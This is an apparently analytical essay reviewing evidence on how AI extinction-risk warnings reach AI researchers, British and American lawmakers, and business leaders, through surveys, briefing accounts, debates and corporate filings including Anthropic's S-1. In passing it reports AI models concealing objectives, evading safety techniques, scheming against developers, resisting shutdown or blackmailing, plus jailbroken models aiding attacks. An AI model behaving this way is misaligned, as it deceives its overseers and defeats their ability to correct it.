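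Participants then rated nine statements, and Field found that their answers tended to form two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and people overstate the catastrophic risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters describe correlations between beliefs, so a participant could agree with statements from both. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

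Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the safety literature may explain much of the scepticism. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated has a magnitude of only 0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers surveyed, who know the terms and work on the risks because they are worried about them, could produce much of the correlation. These results therefore don't show that teaching sceptics the vocabulary would change their minds.

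The reading experiment is a more direct test. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four extracts:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a summary of fears about alignment by an eminent AI researcher.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that concentrates on other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future.
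- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison.

When participants rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small for Field to attribute them to the texts. The warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the WIRED article did. Readers found Russell's extract the most plausible. In one comment that Field quotes, a reader complains that "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." In others, readers object to forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph.

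The experiment was too small to establish that experts hold robust worldviews that resist new arguments, an idea Field thinks the similar responses support. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8 (an invented figure), then with the spread Field reports for the statement that risks are overstated, the difference between two texts' average shifts would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points on a five-point scale. A shift of a third of a point in every reader of one text, a large effect for a few minutes' reading, could easily have gone undetected. People who have just answered a question may also repeat their answer to seem consistent.

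None of the three warnings reported an experiment on a current AI system, although readers in the pilot had asked for empirical evidence. A study that compared researchers' responses to such an experiment and to a philosophical argument for the same conclusion would be more informative than another ranking of essays.

### What a probability of extinction measures

Surveys can at least show whether researchers' views have shifted. In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, asked them what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to this wording. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, from 1,489 answers, according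 to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

The median doubled from 5 to 10, but people tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so a small share of answers changing can produce that jump. The mean rose by only 1.8 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (again an invented figure), the margin of error on that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance could account for the rise. A change in who chose to answer could also account for it, since only about a tenth of the people contacted in 2024 replied.

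Researchers' forecasts of what AI will be able to do have changed more clearly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and being able to try it themselves plausibly influenced researchers more than any essay had. However, researchers can expect AI to arrive sooner without believing that it will be dangerous.

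O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for such probabilities is a mistake. They say the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for anyone who thinks about risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

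In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, from a response rate of 7.6%. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and that public debate exaggerates the extreme threats.

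The critique of probabilities is reasonable, since a respondent who writes "5%" may mean a considered estimate, or just "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". But the open question measures which worry comes first. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and the 3.4% who named existential risk are not evidence that the other 96.6% consider extinction impossible. The 3.4% also depends on how the answers were categorized. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding them all to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could receive several codes. That is still a minority, though about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

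*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and let each of them choose three main concerns for the years to 2030.

 

Researchers could choose three concerns, but only 26.8% picked the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. The centralisation of power came next with 23.5%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. A campaigner who opens with extinction will therefore be raising a danger that many researchers don't put at the top of their list, even if they take it seriously.

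### After the Hugging Face incident

AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues both collected their answers in 2024, before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have affected them. The evidence since then is mostly statements by individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned of the danger from AI, and several well-placed researchers supported him or gave their own estimates.

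*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three estimates would be meaningless because their periods and conditions differ.

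None of these estimates shows that anyone changed their mind. The closest evidence is a statement by Christiano. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But he had worked on alignment for years and gave one of the talks in the 2022 pilot, so his increased worry is a poor guide to whether the typical author of a NeurIPS paper has become more worried.

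The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety-team members are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

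These speakers have the technical background that Ng's interviewer thought Musk and Hawking lacked, and the pilot's readers had asked to hear from AI researchers. Yet some experts remain unconvinced, for much the same reasons those readers gave. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could produce a pathogen capable of killing everyone. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

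The Hugging Face incident does little to address Xing's doubt, which is about laboratory work. Persuading him would require evidence about biology, which another colleague's estimate of the chance of extinction would not provide. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer with any single result, though a warning that included specific predictions for the next year would partly answer it.

The most recent survey suggests that concern has spread well beyond safety teams. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey two years earlier, only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The incidents and resignations of 2026 may not explain the difference, because the surveys asked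 different questions. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly, perhaps because of jobs. Asking the same people the 2024 questions again would better test whether the events of 2026 changed their minds.

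## What works when briefing lawmakers and their staff?

Experiments like Field's are hard to run on legislators, who are busy and unlikely to fill in a questionnaire before and after a meeting. Most of the evidence about briefing them comes from the people who gave the briefings. Two of these people have written long accounts, one about Washington in 2023 and the other about Britain in 2024 and 2025. Both worked for organisations that want action on AI risk, and neither had a comparison group, so their accounts can't show that a meeting changed anyone's mind. The accounts are more useful as records of what lawmakers asked and which answers were poorly received.

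### Meeting congressional staff in 2023

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation with another forum user, hath. Wasil was working on policy for the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its statement on extinction, which came out while he was in Washington. He had little policy experience. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, and one prominent person told him outright not to do it.

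Wasil got meetings easily. He sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, mentioning that he was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI accountability. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

He began by asking whether staffers had questions, and they usually asked him to start. He explained that he was concerned with global security risks from advanced AI, mentioned the extinction statement once it was public, and outlined his ideas for regulation. When he paused, some staffers asked about extinction, and others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies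 build the most advanced ones.

Many staffers could see how AI might threaten global security, though Wasil had expected some of them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Hardly anyone planned to work on the problem, but they were glad that somebody else was. He thinks he mostly moved the issue up each office's list of AI priorities. A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington doubted this was worth much, because other visitors press their own issues on the same staffers, and offices hire people who are good at seeming to listen.

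Staffers often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation. He had only a consultation response of more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he began bringing a one-page summary instead. If he did it again, he would bring a short draft bill. That seems right, because a staffer with many other priorities can mark up two pages of legal text in an afternoon but can't design a licensing system from scratch. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group Wasil later helped start, took this approach. In *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, two of its staff describe drafting a model bill after meeting more than 50 staffers.

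He would also say more about loss of control. In 2023 he listed it among other dangers and rarely made it his main point.

Wasil warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't say when a meeting wasted their time, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. A minority sent him further questions, introduced him to colleagues or showed him work their offices were drafting. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He thinks finding such people was probably most of what the trip achieved.

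### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. MPs have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none, so they welcomed a 45-minute briefing where they could ask "silly questions". Several said that technology firms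 often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

García Martínez learned not to open with her own claim that AI could cause extinction. Lawmakers would ask how, and she felt that, as an adviser at a campaign group, she lacked the standing to convince them. Instead, she showed them the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories. She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some lawmakers remarked on finding Bill Gates there. On loss of control, she could quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had told a security conference in Munich that it "would be catastrophic".

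Some lawmakers replied that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars to do the same. This is a good reply to the charge of hype, but it shows only that the signatories are sincere.

A lawmaker who relies on a list of names also has little to say when a colleague produces a different list. García Martínez wanted people to be able to explain the problem themselves, so she gave them lines to repeat, such as that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a neural network learns from large amounts of data, and its developers can't find out how it works by reading it. In replies on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), she explains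 that she uses this line to address a common misunderstanding. Some lawmakers assumed that if an AI system behaved badly, an engineer must have programmed it to. Others thought that only a conscious or evil system could scheme against its developers.

She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Lawmakers usually understood the comparison, but the conversation could drift to bridges and use up the time. The comparison also supports asking for proof of safety without establishing what proof lawmakers should accept. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but there is no agreed method of proving that a very capable AI system is safe.

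García Martínez also brought evidence of public concern. In YouGov polling commissioned by ControlAI, 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. She also carried recent press articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep. As evidence of the danger itself, she used an experiment on models that scheme against their developers' intentions, run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The experiment came with a video of under two minutes and a report in *The Times*.

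Jargon such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" confused people, and a dense argument might persuade them in the room but soon be forgotten. Lawmakers' own experience of AI could also make them harder to persuade. One staffer told the briefer that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Others were fatalistic, doubting that governments that had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something much more powerful. She would answer that this was a reason to act before the technology was released. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky project. She suggests asking in response whether boards always work perfectly, which challenges that certainty but doesn't show that they would fail in this case.

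She advises keeping about 80% of the pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest, and she judged the results by when people took notes or lost interest. She found staff the best audience for testing new arguments, because they asked more questions and were franker. It is still hard to tell which parts of the pitch mattered, because a lawmaker who supported the campaign had seen the names, the poll and the press cuttings in the same 45 minutes, and had perhaps also liked the person presenting them.

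### What lawmakers agreed to

Like Wasil, García Martínez warns that politicians are polite. Her main test was whether they would support the campaign publicly, and about one in three did. Public support is better evidence than praise because taking a public position can be risky for a politician.

How much an MP's signature shows depends on the statement's wording, which lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* prints in full. The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. An MP who doubts that AI will kill everyone could honestly sign this, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other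 people have said.

ControlAI's own proposals go much further than the statement, which includes none of the measures leticiagarcia describes in her LessWrong replies. She describes an independent regulator with the power to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations, and large cloud providers would have to check who their customers are. In the United States, ControlAI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and the British signatures are weak evidence that lawmakers would agree to that.

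She found that Labour and Conservative meetings were mostly alike, though she had expected them to differ. A person's background, such as experience of regulation or technical training, mattered more than their party.

### What public records confirm

Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, claims that by January 2026 the organisation had briefed over 200 parliamentarians in several countries and won the support of more than 110 British lawmakers. Andrea also credits this work with leading to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

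The House of Lords debated advanced AI twice in January 2026. On January 8, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for members. On January 29, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the official record as republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Foster also thanked ControlAI, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and said that a second debate within a month reflected growing concern.

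So ControlAI helped at least two of the speakers. It is harder to establish that it "sparked" the debates, as its *2025 Impact report* claims. Lord Fairfax's question quoted a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. A peer could have read that warning and submitted a question without any briefing.

The government was not persuaded. On January 29, a minister told the Lords that the best protection for Britain was to become a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Three days earlier, the government had told Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*).

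The claim about Canada is less well supported. Andrea lists the people who testified, including several from ControlAI and allied organisations, but the claim that the briefings led to the hearings comes from ControlAI itself. The number of people briefed also comes only from the campaign.

More recent figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that some ControlAI staff helped found their group and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They report that 125 British lawmakers, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. They also report a 48.5% success rate among politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI. At that rate, 160 meetings with one lawmaker each would produce about 78 signatures, well short of 125. Either many people signed without being won over in a meeting, which lgonza says did happen, or some meetings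 included several lawmakers.

Lawmakers who accept a meeting are also not typical. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 65 of the 650 MPs already worry about AI, and that 40% of them would accept a briefing, against 10% of the other 585. The campaign would meet 26 worried MPs and about 58 others. If only the worried ones signed, 31% of those briefed would sign, close to García Martínez's one in three, even though the briefing had changed nobody's mind. In reality the briefings probably changed some minds, since most of the people she met knew little about AI, and Andrea writes that lawmakers often hadn't heard of the risk before the meeting. But the success rate among lawmakers who accept a meeting is a poor guide to how the others would respond. ControlAI says it contacted all British lawmakers, and the Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two chambers, so about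 7% of MPs had signed.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest. At 125 signatures in 16 months, it gained about 94 a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. ControlAI also started with an unfamiliar issue and about three people working on it in Parliament. Speed in collecting names is a limited measure, though. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and a Climate Change Act followed in 2008. It had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI's closest approach to legislation so far is an amendment, drafted with its input and tabled in March 2026, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, and in early May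 the Commons had yet to consider it.

### What lawmakers worry about anyway

Officials' views can shift substantially without private briefings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships before and after ChatGPT's release, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The 18-point rise in support for regulation has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

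Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but campaigners visiting town councils seem very unlikely to have produced a shift of this size. A released product and a year of news about it are more plausible causes. The results are now dated, and most of the officials surveyed (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The results do support one impression that both briefers had, since 52% of these officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make such decisions and 30% said they did.

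The officials worried most about surveillance, which 83% expected AI to increase, and misinformation (69%). Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms but disagreed more about what to do about them. If national legislators are similar, García Martínez's friendly meetings with both parties may not predict how the parties would vote on a bill.

A subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes what members raised unprompted. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that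 an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American troops use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about AI's use in the war with Iran and its energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, marvelled at an automated factory and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Many of them also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should fund safety research seriously.

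Extinction may still need a careful introduction in Congress, since people who attend a roundtable on AI are as self-selected as those who accept a briefing. The variety of questions is more informative. McGuire feared that an AI would be too scrupulous to fight, and a safety briefing that didn't anticipate this could alarm him about the wrong thing.

In early 2026, a polling firm showed 102 British MPs six arguments against wider use of AI and asked which would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first with 31%, and unpredictable harms second with 29%. The loss of middle-income jobs got 17%, and surveillance and bias only 5%. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the top two are effectively tied. The poll appears in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report that the communications consultancy Teneo wrote to help companies make the case for AI.

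The argument about unpredictable harms, that AI is developing much faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm, comes closest to a warning about existential risk. Nearly a third of MPs chose it, which is encouraging for a campaign like ControlAI's, although some may have been thinking mainly of slow regulation. The survey also asked MPs to guess what would sway their colleagues, and such guesses can be wrong, as Teneo's own experiment on the public shows. People who read that AI can be developed safely tended to find the message believable and relevant, yet 45% of them supported more use of AI, the same share as among people who had read nothing.

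The MPs were also asked about AI's benefits to society, and 64% picked faster diagnosis and new treatments in the National Health Service. A lawmaker being briefed on extinction risk may already have heard about AI's medical benefits. ControlAI allows for this in its statement by praising specialised AI for science and medicine before turning to superintelligence.

### Committee chairs and company briefings

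One reader of Wasil's account was astonished that it never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that a small share of Congress holds most of the power, and that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet, since their offices exist partly to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important. A new bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether members will discuss it and for how long. The bill usually dies there if the chair is unsympathetic or no member makes it a priority, and a bill that goes to several committees can die in any of them. Fifty meetings with junior staff may therefore achieve less than one with the right chair's legislative director, although a newcomer may need those meetings to learn who that person is.

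Universities can sometimes reach committee staff directly. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (August 2023) reported that 28 staffers had attended a three-day workshop at the university, including some from House and Senate committees on commerce and foreign affairs. A workshop of that length has time to cover the doubts and mechanisms that a 45-minute pitch omits.

Frontier developers have better access still. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, has also been holding private roundtables with AI executives. In Britain,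 lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The two counts aren't fully comparable because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, but ministers draft most British legislation.

Developers can tell lawmakers things that campaigners don't know, such as what an unreleased model did in testing, but they also have a commercial interest in the rules that follow. The briefings to the committee were classified, so outside researchers cannot check what the companies emphasised or left out. A committee could reduce this problem by also hearing from independent testers of the same models.

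The strongest reactions that Axios recorded came after a different briefing, in which members watched someone question models whose safeguards had been bypassed. The demonstration showed how such a model could help with a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind". Both had seen the danger for themselves and didn't need eminent signatories to convince them. But the demonstration was about people misusing AI, and the remedy it suggests is stronger safeguards on chatbots. Nobody can similarly demonstrate a future system escaping human control, and the nearest substitutes are experiments like Apollo's or an actual incident.

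The break-in at Hugging Face provided one in July 2026, and by September some senators had gone beyond asking for information. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was planning a bill to ban companies from developing superintelligence and was about to hold a bipartisan briefing for lawmakers on AI's dangers. A senator can get colleagues to attend without sending cold emails, though Republicans who distrust Sanders may discount what they hear.

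## What are business leaders told, and what do they do with it?

The developers that brief lawmakers on their models' hacking abilities also sell those models to companies, and have recently begun selling shares to investors. Only the heads of frontier developers can delay a model, while a bank or a supermarket chain just chooses whether to use it, but the Center for AI Safety's competition treated technology executives as one audience. Most of the evidence about either group comes from surveys in which executives describe themselves and from company filings that lawyers help to write. This evidence is much better at showing which risks companies name than whether a warning changed what they did.

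### Why companies that use AI seldom hear about extinction

In an invented example, a retailer would be worth $110 million with a new AI system and $100 million without it. Its directors believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the retailer's purchase has practically no effect on that chance. Allowing for this risk reduces the expected values to $99 million and $90 million. Buying the system is still the better choice, so a director who fully accepts the warning makes the same decision as one who dismisses it.

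The retailer can avoid a data leak from the system, however, by not buying it, so an adviser who wants to influence the decision will talk about leaks. If the system brings a 10% chance of a leak that would cost $120 million, its expected benefit falls by $12 million, and the retailer does better without it.

The argument is weaker for companies acting together. Their combined spending helps pay for the next model, and a trade association can lobby for regulation. But a board usually asks its advisers about its own company.

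The risks that companies report to their shareholders fit this pattern. Listed American companies must describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing, the 10-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, examined these filings for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) reports that 12% named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did so in filings available by mid-August 2025. Vien (2025) gives 58% for 2024. A later Conference Board count, in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), gives a higher 2025 figure of 83%, presumably because more companies had filed by then.

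In the August count, 38% of companies named damage to reputation, the most common concern. Forty-five companies worried about AI projects that fail to deliver, and 42 about errors in tools that customers use. Cybersecurity was the second most common concern, at 20%, and 41 companies mentioned changing regulation. Disclosures rose especially fast among banks and health care companies, which hold a lot of sensitive data. None of the Conference Board's categories covers extinction or loss of control.

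The sevenfold rise doesn't measure how much more worried executives became. Companies were using more AI, and Vien notes that the Conference Board defines "AI" broadly. A company's lawyers also have good reason to add a risk once competitors mention it, since shareholders may sue over a danger the company left out. The share naming cybersecurity was 20% in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise between those years came from other risks. All these filings predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show how companies reacted to it.

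### What executives say they fear

In the best-known survey of executives, taken at a Yale University summit in June 2023, the month after the Center for AI Safety's statement, 42% of chief executives said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. "It's pretty dark and alarming," the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld told CNN (Egan, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*). According to Fortune (2023), 119 chief executives took part, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and 34% chose ten years while 8% chose five.

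This was a small poll at an invitation-only event, and its wording makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI has the "potential" to destroy humanity. The poll also didn't measure whether any of the 119 changed their plans at work afterward.

More recent surveys are mostly about respondents' own companies. In The Conference Board's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026), a survey of more than 1,700 executives, 38% of American chief executives expected AI to affect their companies negatively that year. Worldwide the figure was 30%, higher than for political polarisation (26%) or climate events (17%). Yet their first priority for AI was to measure the return on their spending. In the same survey, 54% of American chief executives chose cyberattacks, the leading geopolitical worry, according to Fox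 Business' *US CEOs fear economic uncertainty more than their global peers* (2026).

When chief executives call AI a risk, the risk they mean may have little to do with safety. *축복인가 재앙인가...美 CEO들 “산업 최대 위험 요소는 AI”* reports on a smaller survey from February 2026, in which 60% of 142 American chief executives named AI and new technology as a major risk to their industry. It was the top risk for the first time since the survey added AI in 2024. The same survey found chief executives much more confident about the economy than a quarter earlier, and the share planning to increase capital spending had risen from 22% to 35%. The Korean report interprets the worry as uncertainty about how quickly AI is reshaping markets. An executive with that worry may respond by buying more AI before a competitor does.

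Many chief executives feel pressure to adopt AI quickly. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) summarises a survey by the software firm Dataiku in which 80% felt their jobs were at risk unless they delivered clear gains from AI this year. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, 61% said their boards were rushing into AI. Dataiku also found that 57% thought an AI failure could set off a crisis that would damage customers' trust or the brand. Both firms sell help with AI, so they benefit if executives feel anxious. Still, the answers suggest that executives can lose their jobs either by moving too slowly or by approving a system that fails.

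Finance chiefs have similarly practical concerns. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), their main worries were uncertain costs, transparency and risk management.

### What Anthropic told people buying its shares

Frontier developers can't leave out extinction so easily, because their own leaders talk about it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay of nearly 20,000 words arguing that humanity "needs to wake up" to the dangers of powerful AI. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes his view that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He has also put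 the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Anthropic then had to describe the danger to investors. A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time files a prospectus, the S-1, which sets out its finances and the risks of buying them. In September, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle "a doozy of a risk factor", and its business reporters tried drafting one.

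Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its IPO, became public on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The company warns that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, reports that the company also says models could resist being shut down and even resort to blackmail.

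Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft gave them about 80 of 261 pages, against 48 for the business itself. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had given risks about 38 of 277 pages in its own prospectus. But page count is a poor measure of candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue if it happens.

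Nolan calls the filing perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, takes nearly the opposite view. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while thezvi is comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

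The wording supports some of his complaint. "Could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and Amodei's one in four. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". A reader might conclude that a responsible company has the problem under control, although Anthropic adds that it can give no assurance that its efforts will succeed.

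Anthropic also describes slowing down differently to investors than to the public. In September Amodei publicly called for a coordinated slowdown. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also expects to lose to competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks Anthropic can't remove alone.

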